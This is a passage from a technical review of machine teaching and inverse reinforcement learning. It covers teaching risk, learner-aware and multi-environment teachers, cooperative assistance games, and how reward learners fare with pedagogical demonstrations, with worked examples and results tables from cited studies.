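This is the ratio from Bayes' rule for the literal learner, with the learner's current policy in place of the rival reward function. The teacher needs to know what the learner would do but not how it updates, so the rule also works for learners that copy actions without inferring a reward. Yengera and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, the error of one common type of IRL learner shrinks by at least a constant factor with each lesson.

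### Learners who see or want something different

All these teachers assume that the learner can see the features that matter. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) shows what can happen when it can't. Its example is a row of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 points (before rescaling). The best policy is to go to the right-hand end and alternate between the last two cells, earning an average of 0.75 points per step.

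The learner, however, can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. It tries to match how often the teacher visits that cell, and it could do this equally well by going to the left-hand end, where it would lose 0.75 points per step. A safer teacher goes to the middle and alternates between the third and fourth cells. This demonstration is deliberately imperfect and earns only 0.25 points per step, but in the worst case it teaches this learner better than a perfect one, because a learner who goes the wrong way then loses only 0.25.

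Haug and colleagues call their measure of the danger the *teaching risk*. With the reward weights scaled to length 1, it is the length of the part that the learner can't see. In the five-cell example the risk is 1, the highest possible value, because the only cell the learner can recognise has no reward. The risk would fall to 0.77 if the learner could also recognise one of the end cells, and to 0.45 if it could recognise both.

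One algorithm teaches features as well as demonstrations. Teaching a feature might mean adding a sensor to a car or telling a person what to look for. The algorithm always picks the feature that most reduces the risk, which describes how badly the learner could do in the worst case. In simulations, this worked better than teaching features at random and almost as well as simulating the learner's response to every possible feature, which takes much longer. Many learners with a high risk still did well.

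A learner may also see everything but refuse to copy some of it. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a vegetarian who watches someone roast a chicken. In the paper's simulations, an agent collects stars worth 1 point and plus signs worth 0.9. The best policy is to go to the nearest star and stay there. Some learners avoid cells of certain colours, which are often close to the stars.

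| Learner | Reward after optimal demonstrations | Reward when the teacher allows for the learner's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Avoids cells at or next to the stars | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Avoids these and some others | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Avoids the most cells | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The optimal demonstrations teach almost nothing to a learner who avoids stars, because they only show stars being collected. A teacher who knows about this preference collects plus signs instead. A teacher who doesn't know the learner's preferences usually needs feedback to do better than ignoring them. By watching what the learner does after each lesson, it can work out which behaviour the learner will accept. Two algorithms that did this performed nearly as well as a teacher who knew the preferences from the start.

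### Teaching in several environments

Demonstrations that teach a learner enough for one network may not teach it enough for another. The demonstrations from B and C narrow the penalty for mud to between 2 and 4 points, and any value in this range leads to the right choice from all four starting points. Suppose the robot then moves to a new network, where it can avoid a mud tile by taking three extra steps. If the true penalty is 3.5, it should go round, but a learner that settled on 2.5 would cross and score half a point less than by going round.

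Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) developed a teacher for this problem in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous. Each environment allows certain trade-offs between features, and feedback there can reveal only the weights that affect those trade-offs. For example, if the first network has no gravel, no lesson there can reveal gravel's weight. A second environment helps if it offers a trade-off that no combination of those in the first can reproduce.

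A grid's layout affects how much demonstrations can reveal about the reward function, even when the features are the same. The researchers generated 200 grids of six cells, each with two kinds of cell, and worked out which reward functions would fit all the optimal demonstrations. The range of these functions was narrow for some layouts and wide for others.

Their teacher can also use four kinds of feedback, each of which shows that one trajectory is at least as good as another:

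- In a demonstration, the teacher's route beats the alternatives from the same place.
- In a comparison, the teacher looks at two trajectories and picks the better one.
- In a correction, the teacher improves a trajectory that the robot has just carried out.
- In an emergency stop, the teacher halts the robot, which shows that staying put is better than what the robot was about to do.

A learner who trusts the teacher completely can turn all of these kinds of feedback into half-spaces, just as SCOT does with demonstrations. The researchers can therefore measure how much each kind narrows down the reward function.

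With unlimited feedback, comparisons teach the most, except in degenerate environments where other kinds of feedback already provide the same constraints. Comparisons can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones or two from different starting points, whereas demonstrations only show that the best trajectory beats the rest. With a limited number of queries, demonstrations teach more. If there are four possible actions, each step of a demonstration compares the chosen action with three others, while a comparison gives only one half-space constraint. In a small test grid, demonstrations left the least ambiguity for every budget from 1 to 20 queries, although comparisons were nearly as good by 15.

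These budgets count a whole demonstration and a single comparison as one query each. A person might need much longer to demonstrate a route than to say which of two is better, so demonstrations may not be the quickest option in practice.

The algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), chooses greedily in two rounds. It first lists every distinct half-space that any feedback in the training environments could provide. In the first round, it keeps adding the environment that offers the most uncovered half-spaces until the chosen environments cover the whole list. In the second, it picks individual pieces of feedback from those environments in the same way. It prioritizes using few environments over using little feedback.

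As the paper describes it, HSCOT removes duplicate half-spaces but not redundant ones. In the mud example, it would have to cover $m \ge 1$ as well as $m \ge 2$. Leaving in redundant half-spaces made SCOT's lessons almost four times as long, so HSCOT's might also be longer than necessary.

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT in two sets of 50 simulated environments. One set contained grids with 36 cells, and the other contained mazes where the agent had to reach a goal without touching lava. The environments in each set shared a reward function, and the researchers kept ten from each set for testing. They compared HSCOT with a teacher that picked the same amount of feedback at random across the environments.

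In the grids, HSCOT's learners lost no reward in the unseen environments, whichever kind of feedback they received. In the lava mazes they lost almost none. Learners taught at random lost more in both. HSCOT also used fewer environments on average, although the difference was sometimes small:

| Feedback | Grids: HSCOT | Grids: random | Lava mazes: HSCOT | Lava mazes: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
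| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Learners learned the least from emergency stops. Across the paper's 50 lava mazes, their average loss was 0.188 after emergency stops and zero after the other kinds of feedback. But when the teacher chose feedback at random, stops worked better than comparisons in the mazes. Avoiding lava matters most there, and people stop a robot just before it enters the lava, whereas two random trajectories often don't differ in their contact with it.

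The researchers also report that HSCOT covered every half-space, which is unsurprising because it runs until it has done so, while the random teacher covered only a small fraction. The losses in unseen environments are better evidence, but they don't show how much the choice of environments contributed. The random teacher also used several environments, and the tests didn't include a teacher restricted to one environment or one that chose all its feedback in a single round. The argument for using more than one environment therefore rests mainly on the theorem. All the feedback was simulated and error-free, and the researchers leave noisy human feedback to future work.

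### Why these teachers rarely make detours

SCOT and most related algorithms select only from demonstrations that follow the optimal policy, so they mainly vary where a demonstration starts. Participants in Ho and colleagues' experiments could not choose their starting point, so they taught by changing their actions, for instance by taking detours over safe tiles. If delay reduces the reward at all, SCOT would never select such a detour. It would instead search for a starting tile from which the best route crosses the colour being taught.

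The restriction makes sense for a learner who assumes that every action is optimal. Suppose the teacher at C takes the four-step detour only to show that mud is bad. The learner concludes that $m$ is at least 4, which is false, and no later demonstration can correct this because the learner has already ruled out the true value. A learner who allows for mistakes would only become somewhat more confident that $m$ is large.

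A few machine teachers depart from optimal behaviour. The teachers in Haug and colleagues' and Tschiatschek and colleagues' work do so because the learner can't see or won't copy the best policy. In *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (Walsh and Goschin, 2012), the teacher can switch between policies to teach different parts of an environment. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) suggests that showing only optimal behaviour may be one reason people struggle to learn complicated robot policies. Narayan's learners also see a robot make mistakes, but they know these are mistakes and have to correct them, so they have no reason to draw the false conclusion that the detour at C would invite.

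## Demonstrating to a robot that will act on what it learns

The goal of the machine teachers described so far is the learner's knowledge, and belief-directed planning gives the demonstrator an extra reward for it. People often have a more practical reason to teach. Someone who shows a robot how to stock a kitchen wants a well-stocked kitchen, and cares about the robot's knowledge only because the robot will act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this situation as a game in which teaching can be the best move even though neither player has it as a goal.

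### A shared reward that only one player knows

In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which many researchers now call an *assistance game*, a human and a robot act in the same environment. The game has states, transition probabilities and a discount factor, as an MDP does, but the next state depends on both players' actions. The reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$ from the start. The robot starts out knowing only how probable each value of $\theta$ is, but it can see the state and the human's actions.

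Both players receive the same reward, so the human gains whenever the robot learns something that improves its later actions. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though the reward function does not reward either directly. The robot does not adopt the human's desires as its own. If it learns that a person wants coffee in the morning, its task is to get coffee for that person.

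The human has this reason to teach only if their actions can change what the robot does next. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, studied a game in which the robot commits to a policy at the start of each episode and the human then responds. For example, the robot decides which doors in a maze to unlock, and the human walks to a target whose location the robot doesn't know. The robot can learn a lot by choosing a layout in which the human's route reveals where the target is. But the human in this game takes the best route, because the robot has already settled its policy for the episode.

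Teaching by demonstration is a special case of the assistance game, with two phases. In the *learning phase*, the human and the robot take turns acting, and the robot learns about $\theta$ from what the human does. In the *deployment phase*, the robot acts alone and gets no more evidence, so its best policy is to maximise the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it still considers possible.

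### Two players as one planner

Planning for two cooperating players who know different things is usually extremely hard, because each has to allow for everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game, only $\theta$ is private. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything except $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "make tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich". The human follows the rule, and the coordinator learns about $\theta$ from the human's action.

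The coordinator faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), an MDP in which the planner can't see part of the state and has to plan with probabilities instead. The hidden state combines the state of the world with $\theta$, so 100 world states and five possible goals give 500 combinations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the state of the world and the robot's current belief about $\theta$, so the players can ignore how the robot arrived at that belief.

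This makes the problem much easier than the general two-player one, but the coordinator still has many rules to choose from. With four human actions and five possible goals, it chooses among $4^5 = 1{,}024$ rules at each step. The solution also assumes that the players can agree on their policies before the human learns $\theta$.

### Paperclips and staples

A small example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why an expert's performance may not be the best demonstration. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

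An expert who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item is worth more. Making one of each is worth 1, which is as good as making two of the more valuable item only when $\theta = 1/2$. A robot that expects such an expert therefore makes 90 staples after seeing two staples and 90 paperclips after seeing two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that $\theta = 1/2$ and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, while 90 of one item would be worth $90 \times 1/2 = 45$.

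Now suppose that $\theta = 0.48$, so that staples are worth slightly more.

| Human makes | Value of the human's items | Robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.04 | 90 staples | 46.80 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | **51.00** |
| Two paperclips | 0.96 | 90 paperclips | 43.20 | 44.16 |

The expert makes two staples. A human who plans for the robot's response makes one of each, which earns 0.04 less at first but 3.20 more from what the robot does next. For any $\theta$, making one of each leads to a total of 51, two staples to $92(1-\theta)$, and two paperclips to $92\theta$. One of each is therefore best when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554.

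The robot has no reason to change its responses even if it knows the human is choosing this way. After seeing one of each, it knows only that $\theta$ lies in this range. The average is still 1/2, so making 50 of each is still best. The two policies are therefore in *equilibrium*, meaning neither player could do better by changing their own policy alone.

This example proves that expert demonstrations are not always the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects an expert. It doesn't show that they are usually bad or that the difference is large. The teaching human acts just like the expert for 89 per cent of the possible values of $\theta$, and teaching raises the average total only from 69 to about 69.3. The human also has to know exactly how the robot will respond. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that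 help a robot learn quickly. This prediction about people needs experimental evidence as well as a proof.

### Finding an instructive route

Checking every possibility works for paperclips but not for larger tasks, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also developed an approximate method. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in SCOT, and that the robot looks for a reward function that would explain the feature counts it observes. The method first calculates $\phi_\theta$, the average feature counts that the robot would expect to see under the true reward function. It then picks the trajectory

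$$\tau^H = \arg\max_{\tau} \; \phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta \, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is the trajectory's own feature counts. The first term is the reward that the human collects during the demonstration. The second is a penalty for giving the robot misleading counts, and $\eta$ sets its weight.

In an invented example, spot A is worth 1 point per step and spot B is worth 0.9. The robot expects people to make mistakes, so over many ten-step trips it would expect an average of six steps at A and four at B. An expert who spends all ten steps at A earns 10 points, but the penalty for differing from those averages is $(4^2 + 4^2)\eta = 32\eta$. Ignoring travel, a demonstrator who spends six steps at A and four at B earns 9.6 points with no penalty. The second route is better whenever $\eta$ is above 0.0125, and it conveys in one demonstration what the robot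 would otherwise have to learn from many.

The researchers tested this method in simulations of a robot moving around a grid. The reward on each map was a mixture of three or ten smooth bumps with random positive or negative heights. The robot was given the locations of the bumps but not their heights. During the first half of the game, a simulated human steered the robot from the middle of the map. The robot then started from a random place and acted on what it had learned.

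For each number of bumps, the researchers generated 500 sets of heights and tested both an expert and an instructive demonstrator on every set. They measured the robot's mistakes in three ways:

- regret, which is how much reward the robot lost by acting on its inferred reward function instead of the true one
- the difference between the routes that the inferred and true reward functions would produce (KL divergence)
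- the distance between the inferred and true rewards across the map

The instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures (p < .0001). On the map mentioned earlier, where the expert stayed at the most rewarding spot, the instructive demonstrator also visited a second rewarding area. On the second and third measures, the advantage was larger with three bumps than with ten, perhaps because a short route can convey three numbers more easily than ten.

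How much the robot learned also depended on how skilled it expected the human to be. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any route, while one that expects perfection can't distinguish between reward functions that share the same best route. Regret was lowest between these extremes. However, all the demonstrators were simulated, and they planned for the same algorithm the robot used.

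### A robot that expects to be taught

The robot on the grid is a literal learner, so only the human takes the other player's reasoning into account. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) modeled the case where both do. They adapted Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching by example, but the human in their model cares about the robot's belief only as a means to making the shared task go well.

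Let $Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ be the total reward that the pair can expect when the robot's belief is $b$ and they take these two actions. The human sees the robot's action first and then chooses in the Boltzmann manner. The robot uses the same probabilities to update its belief:

$$\pi_H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\{\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\}$$

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\; b(\theta)$$

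Here $\beta$ is one divided by the temperature used earlier, so a higher value means fewer mistakes. The two equations depend on each other because an action's usefulness depends on what the robot will conclude from it, and the robot's conclusion depends on how useful the action would be under each goal. A *pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium* is a solution in which the human's choices and the robot's interpretations are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues find one by starting at the last step of the task and working backwards.

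In this model, a change in the robot's belief is valuable only if it changes what the robot does, so the model doesn't need the separate weight that belief-directed planning puts on changes in belief.

In a cooking task called ChefWorld, a human and a robot make soup or salad together. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toast but no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toast. Either player can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. The human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that they want salad. The human takes the same actions with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, including waiting on the second turn. The literal robot fails to work out the recipe, but the pragmatic one reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and the two make soup.

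Fisac and colleagues also compared the two approaches with four possible recipes. In the standard approach, the human ignores what the robot will infer, and the robot takes the human's actions literally. The table shows how often each pair made the right meal.

| Human's behaviour | Standard IRL | Pragmatic-pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| Many mistakes (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Some mistakes (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
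| Few mistakes (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

When the human makes many mistakes, neither approach works well, because a deliberate signal is hard to tell apart from an accident. These figures compare whole pairs, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the human's teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation.

The game can also have more than one equilibrium. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for the blue object seems natural, but pressing blue for the red object works just as well if the robot interprets it that way. If the two players follow different conventions, the robot brings the wrong object every time. People often settle on whichever convention stands out, but the equations above do not favour it.

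### A faster way to solve the game

The coordinator's long list of rules soon makes assistance games impossible to solve exactly. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found that the planner doesn't need this list. In a Bellman update, a planner calculates the value of acting now from the values it has already calculated for later. At that point, the planner knows what the robot would do after each possible human action. Since the human knows $\theta$, the planner can work out which action the human would prefer.

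Suppose that a plan $\sigma$ tells the robot to take action $a^R$ now and then to follow the plan $v(a^H)$ if the human does $a^H$. If $s$ includes both the state of the world and $\theta$, the value of this plan is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

The maximum replaces the search over rules, so the planner now compares only the robot's own actions. Malik and colleagues proved that it still finds an optimal policy. To allow for human mistakes, the planner can instead average over the actions the human is likely to take, for instance under a Boltzmann model.

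They tested the update on another cooking task. At each step, each player either prepares one unit of an ingredient or waits, so with two ingredients each player has three actions.

| Possible recipes | Choices per step, old method | Choices per step, new method | Time, old method | Time, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | 3 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
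| 5 | 729 | 3 | Out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | 3 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times as fast as the old one. With three ingredients, it took five seconds, while the old method had not finished after two hours. The update also improved approximate planners. Given an hour on a game with five ingredients, one of them found the best possible plan when it used the update, but only a plan with a value of zero when it didn't.

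These faster methods let the researchers study how the human teaches in larger games. In one game, a sandwich needs one unit of meat and two of bread, while soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot begins with meat. A human who ignores what the robot will infer may start with bread for either meal, which leaves the robot unsure which one to make. In the optimal solution, the human makes tomatoes for soup and does nothing for a sandwich. Waiting would waste time for someone cooking alone, but it doesn't delay this pair because each player can add one unit of bread on the next turn.

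Choosing to wait is partly a convention. Making bread would work equally well if the robot knew that anyone who wanted soup would make tomatoes. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) describes a similar signal in a different kind of system, in which a simulated person and an assistant were trained together by deep reinforcement learning. The assistant learned from the simulated person's movements, and sometimes from their staying still, which shapes to collect.

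Malik and colleagues also varied the human and the robot separately, in a game with four recipes. A human who taught and made no mistakes succeeded every time with three of the four robots, including a literal one that expected a perfect expert. With the fourth, a literal robot that expected mistakes, the same human succeeded only 75 per cent of the time. Averaged over the four robots, humans who taught succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time even if they made some mistakes, compared with 70 per cent or less for humans who didn't teach. In this game, the human's choice of actions mattered more than the robot's interpretation of them. Ho and colleagues found much the same with people watching the tile and jumper games.

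A pilot study tested the idea with 12 people, most with a technical background. Each person cooked with two virtual robots, a "student" that expected to be taught and an "observer" that didn't. The student robot's advantage was marginal overall (p = .08) and appeared only in the hardest game, which had five recipes. Ten of the 12 preferred the student, but the researchers had told them which robot was which, and this may have affected their opinions. Many said they had behaved the same way with both robots. One had picked ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible".

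### What is still too hard to compute

The new update removes one source of difficulty, but the planner still has to consider every belief that the robot might reach. Fisac and colleagues point out that solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, as are the observer-aware planning problems described earlier. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, still consider this kind of planning intractable for a robot that has to respond as it works. Their method avoids it by using a single round of reasoning, but only in games where the human can signal any goal without penalty.

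Researchers can solve much larger games if they don't model the human as planning around the robot's beliefs. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. They first fixed a model of the human, based partly on recordings of five people, and then trained the assistant to respond to it. This solves for the assistant's strategy but not the human's, so the simulated human doesn't adjust its lessons to what the assistant still has to learn.

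*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets both players learn, but in a simpler game. In each round, the human sees what they currently want and takes one action, the assistant responds with one action, and both see the reward. With ten possible wants and five actions for each player, even this game allows about 30 billion pairs of policies.

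Their solution also addresses the problem of the blue and red buttons. The human's algorithm rarely changes its policy, so each action keeps the same meaning long enough for the assistant to learn it by trial and error. The assistant's algorithm adapts quickly when the human's policy changes. Over many rounds, the two earn on average at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

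This is the same fraction as in the guarantee for choosing demonstrations greedily, and it arises for a related reason. A new response adds less when the assistant has already learned many others. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

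The average shortfall from this guarantee roughly halves each time the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a new policy through a sequence of actions, four times as many rounds are enough to halve the shortfall. These results cover only one-step rounds in which the assistant sees the reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open what happens in longer interactions where the human wants the same thing throughout, as someone demonstrating a task usually does.

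## What learning algorithms gain from taught demonstrations

Most IRL algorithms are literal learners, meaning they assume the demonstrator is only trying to do the task well. A teacher who takes detours to instruct them breaks that assumption, so it is not obvious that they should learn more from a teacher than from an expert who ignores them.

### A test with an ordinary IRL algorithm

Ho and colleagues tried this in 2016 with maximum-likelihood IRL, which looks for the reward function that makes the observed actions as probable as possible. The algorithm starts with a guess at the value of each kind of tile and adjusts those values to make the demonstration more likely. It can assign a tile any value, such as −0.7 for orange, whereas the learner in their teaching model is limited to eight reward functions.

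The researchers gave the learning algorithm the paths that people had taken in the coloured-tile game, along with the two highest-ranked paths from the ordinary planning model and from the teaching model. They let it assign a positive value only to the goal tile. The values it learned were closer to the true ones after showing than after doing, whether people or models had produced the paths.

The paper reports this result in a short paragraph and a chart, without a statistical test. A referee of the paper by Ho and colleagues had suggested a more direct measure, the reward an agent would collect by acting on what the algorithm had learned. Distance is a rough substitute because an agent that sets the penalty for a dangerous tile at 5 points instead of 2 is off by 3 points but will usually choose the same routes.

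### Why a literal learner can gain, and when it goes wrong

The fork from earlier shows where the gain comes from. If orange is worth $w$ points and $\lambda = 1$, the learner assigns probability $e^w/(1+e^w)$ to an expert crossing it. Suppose orange is safe, so the correct value is $w = 0$.

| What the demonstrator does | Best-fitting value of orange | Best-fitting value if it can't be positive |
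|---|---|---|
| Takes a white route that never meets orange | Any value fits equally well | Any value fits equally well |
| Crosses orange once | Rises without limit | 0 |
| Crosses orange three times | Rises without limit | 0 |
| Crosses once and goes round once | 0 | 0 |
| Goes round once | Falls without limit | Falls without limit |

An efficient player often takes the white route, which leaves the algorithm's initial value for orange unchanged. A player who crosses orange provides evidence about that value. The algorithm incorrectly processes the crossing as ordinary play rather than teaching, but this does no harm, because an expert who was only playing for points could have taken the same path without losing any.

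The ban on positive values matters a great deal here because it rules out the mistake described earlier, where a learner takes repeated crossings as a sign that orange is valuable.

Detours are also more misleading when they lose points. Suppose crossing orange takes two extra steps and each step loses 1 point. A teacher makes the detour once and takes the direct route once. An algorithm that can assign positive values assigns orange exactly 2 points, since that would make up for the extra steps.

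*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a more general theoretical result by Skalse and Abate. With enough data, a learner that assumes a Boltzmann expert is guaranteed to find the right policy only if the demonstrator takes optimal actions more often than others. Detours over safe tiles in the tile game meet this condition, but a teacher who regularly accepts a loss to teach something doesn't.

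### Two kinds of teacher and two kinds of learner

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, varied the teacher and the learner separately. Both were neural networks that learned by trial and error. In the main task, a simulated robot arm arranges three coloured blocks. Nine yes-or-no facts describe each arrangement: which pairs of blocks are close together, and which blocks are on top of which others. The 35 physically possible combinations of these facts are the goals.

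One arrangement can satisfy several goals. Suppose the red and green blocks are side by side, the blue one is further away, and the teacher wants blue next to green. If the teacher pushes blue over to the other two, the learner can't tell whether blue was supposed to be near green or near red. Moving green over to blue makes the goal clear.

All the agents infer a goal $g$ from a demonstration $d$ in the same way:

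$$P(g \mid d) \;\propto\; P(g) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

This is the literal learner's version of Bayes' rule, except that $\pi$ is the agent's own policy instead of an ideal expert's. In effect, the agent looks for the goal that would have led it to act as the demonstrator did. An untrained agent is bad at this because it acts much the same whatever its goal.

In each round of training, the teacher demonstrates a goal, the learner guesses what it was, and the teacher says whether the guess is right. If it is, the demonstration joins the learner's training data with a higher reward than the learner can earn by itself. The learner then tries to reach the goal it guessed. The four agents differ only in what earns them a reward:

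| Agent | What earns a reward |
|---|---|
| Plain teacher | Reaching the goal |
| Pedagogical teacher | Reaching the goal, plus 1 point if it can infer that goal from its own movements |
| Literal learner | Reaching the goal, and demonstrations it has interpreted correctly |
| Pragmatic learner | The same, plus 1 point if it can infer the goal from its own movements |

The extra point changed how the teacher behaved. The researchers listed situations where two goals are easy to confuse and had each teacher demonstrate both goals. The plain teacher's two demonstrations achieved the same goal 64 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the pedagogical teacher's.

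The next table shows how well each pair did with different numbers of demonstrations per goal.

| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred, 100 | Goals inferred, 500 | Goals inferred, 1,000 | Goals reached, 100 | Goals reached, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, literal | 31% | 69% | 75% | 50% | 93% |
| Plain, pragmatic | 61% | 76% | 76% | 85% | 97% |
| Pedagogical, literal | 50% | 79% | 80% | 63% | 95% |
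| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69% | 82% | 85% | 89% | 97% |

The second row from the bottom shows how teaching affected ordinary learners. A literal learner gained from a pedagogical teacher at every number of demonstrations tested, and it inferred goals better from 500 taught demonstrations per goal than from 1,000 plain ones. But each learner's inferences were tested on its own teacher's demonstrations, and the pedagogical teacher's are easier to interpret, so the share of goals reached is a fairer measure of what the learner can do by itself. Teaching raised that share for a literal learner by about 13 percentage points with 100 demonstrations per goal but by only about 1 point with 1,000, so its main benefit was to reduce the number of demonstrations the learner needed.

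Giving 100 demonstrations for each of 35 goals still required a large total of 3,500. With 10 per goal, no teacher-learner pair mastered all the goals, but the pedagogical teacher and pragmatic learner still did best.

This study also uses "pragmatic" in an unusual sense. A pragmatic learner normally assumes that the demonstrator is teaching, but this one has no model of the teacher. Its extra reward only encourages it to act differently for different goals, which makes its own policy a better guide to what someone else is doing. This is why the reward helped even with a plain teacher, doubling the share of goals inferred at 100 demonstrations. The result is therefore not evidence that learners gain from assuming they are being taught.

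The researchers measured how fast each pair of teacher and learner learned in a simpler task, in which an agent draws two balls from a bucket. Drawing pink then orange, or orange twice, achieves goal 1, while drawing orange then pink achieves both goals 1 and 2. To teach goal 1, the pedagogical teacher always drew pink then orange, but the plain teacher sometimes drew orange then pink, which left the goal ambiguous. Learners consistently learned faster from the pedagogical teacher, and a pragmatic learner gained a further advantage only with that teacher. With the pedagogical teacher, the pragmatic learner learned to reach every goal twice as fast as the literal learner did with the plain teacher.

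The pedagogical teacher judges a demonstration by what it would itself infer, so it can't adapt to a learner that would infer something different. Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues later built teachers that do adapt (*Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, 2023), but those teachers' demonstrations show where objects are to a learner that already has a goal.

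### Copying the actions or inferring the goal

Clearer demonstrations can also help learners that don't use Bayes' rule. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained a separate neural network to predict the goal directly from a demonstration, using examples labelled with the correct goal. It got 68 per cent right after training on 1,000 plain demonstrations per goal and 82 per cent after 1,000 pedagogical ones. With 100 per goal, the figures were 38 and 46 per cent.

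Behavioural cloning copies the actions themselves, so it may also copy those meant only to teach. If someone crosses an orange tile three times to show that it is safe, a reward learner gets useful evidence and can then plan a short route, but a cloned policy may cross the tile three times. When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues added a cloning step to their best learner, the share of goals it inferred fell from 69 to 2 per cent, because copying disturbed the action probabilities the learner uses to infer goals. They ran this version only with pedagogical demonstrations, so the result doesn't show whether cloning does better or worse with plain ones.

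At the extreme, a taught demonstration conveys the goal without doing any of the task. Schwarzer and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and move it to a destination. In the demonstrations, the arm only reached towards the destination, without picking anything up.

Their method, supervised reward inference, learns what behaviour means from tasks whose rewards are already known. One neural network $f$ condenses a set of demonstrations $T$ into a summary of the task. A second network $g$ takes this summary and a state $S$ and predicts the reward there. Training makes the predictions as close as possible to the true reward $R(S)$:

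$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\big(g(S, f(T)) - R(S)\big)^2\right]$$

For a new task, the robot watches some demonstrations, predicts the rewards and uses those rewards to learn a policy by trial and error. The researchers scored each policy by how close it came to the goal, with 1 for reaching it and 0 for getting no closer than at the start. After watching gestures, the robot scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Three imitation methods scored zero or less.

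This is good evidence that copying is the wrong way to use a gesture. But AIRL, one of the three methods that failed, also infers a reward function. It treats demonstrations as near-optimal attempts at the task, which a gesture is not. Inferring a reward function therefore isn't enough if the learner's model of how behaviour relates to goals is wrong.

Supervised reward inference learned this relationship from 1,280 practice tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. The imitation methods had no such data. When the demonstrations instead circled a wrong position, supervised reward inference scored 0.78 with the full data and 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states for each. It also relies on people behaving as they did in the training data, so a system trained on gestures could misread someone who is simply doing the task.

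Schwarzer and colleagues did not compare gestures with demonstrations that a teacher had chosen to be as informative as possible. Another recent approach, *Masked IRL* (2025), leaves the demonstrations unchanged and adds spoken or written instructions to indicate which features matter. It addresses the problem that reward models learn to rely on accidental features of a demonstration.

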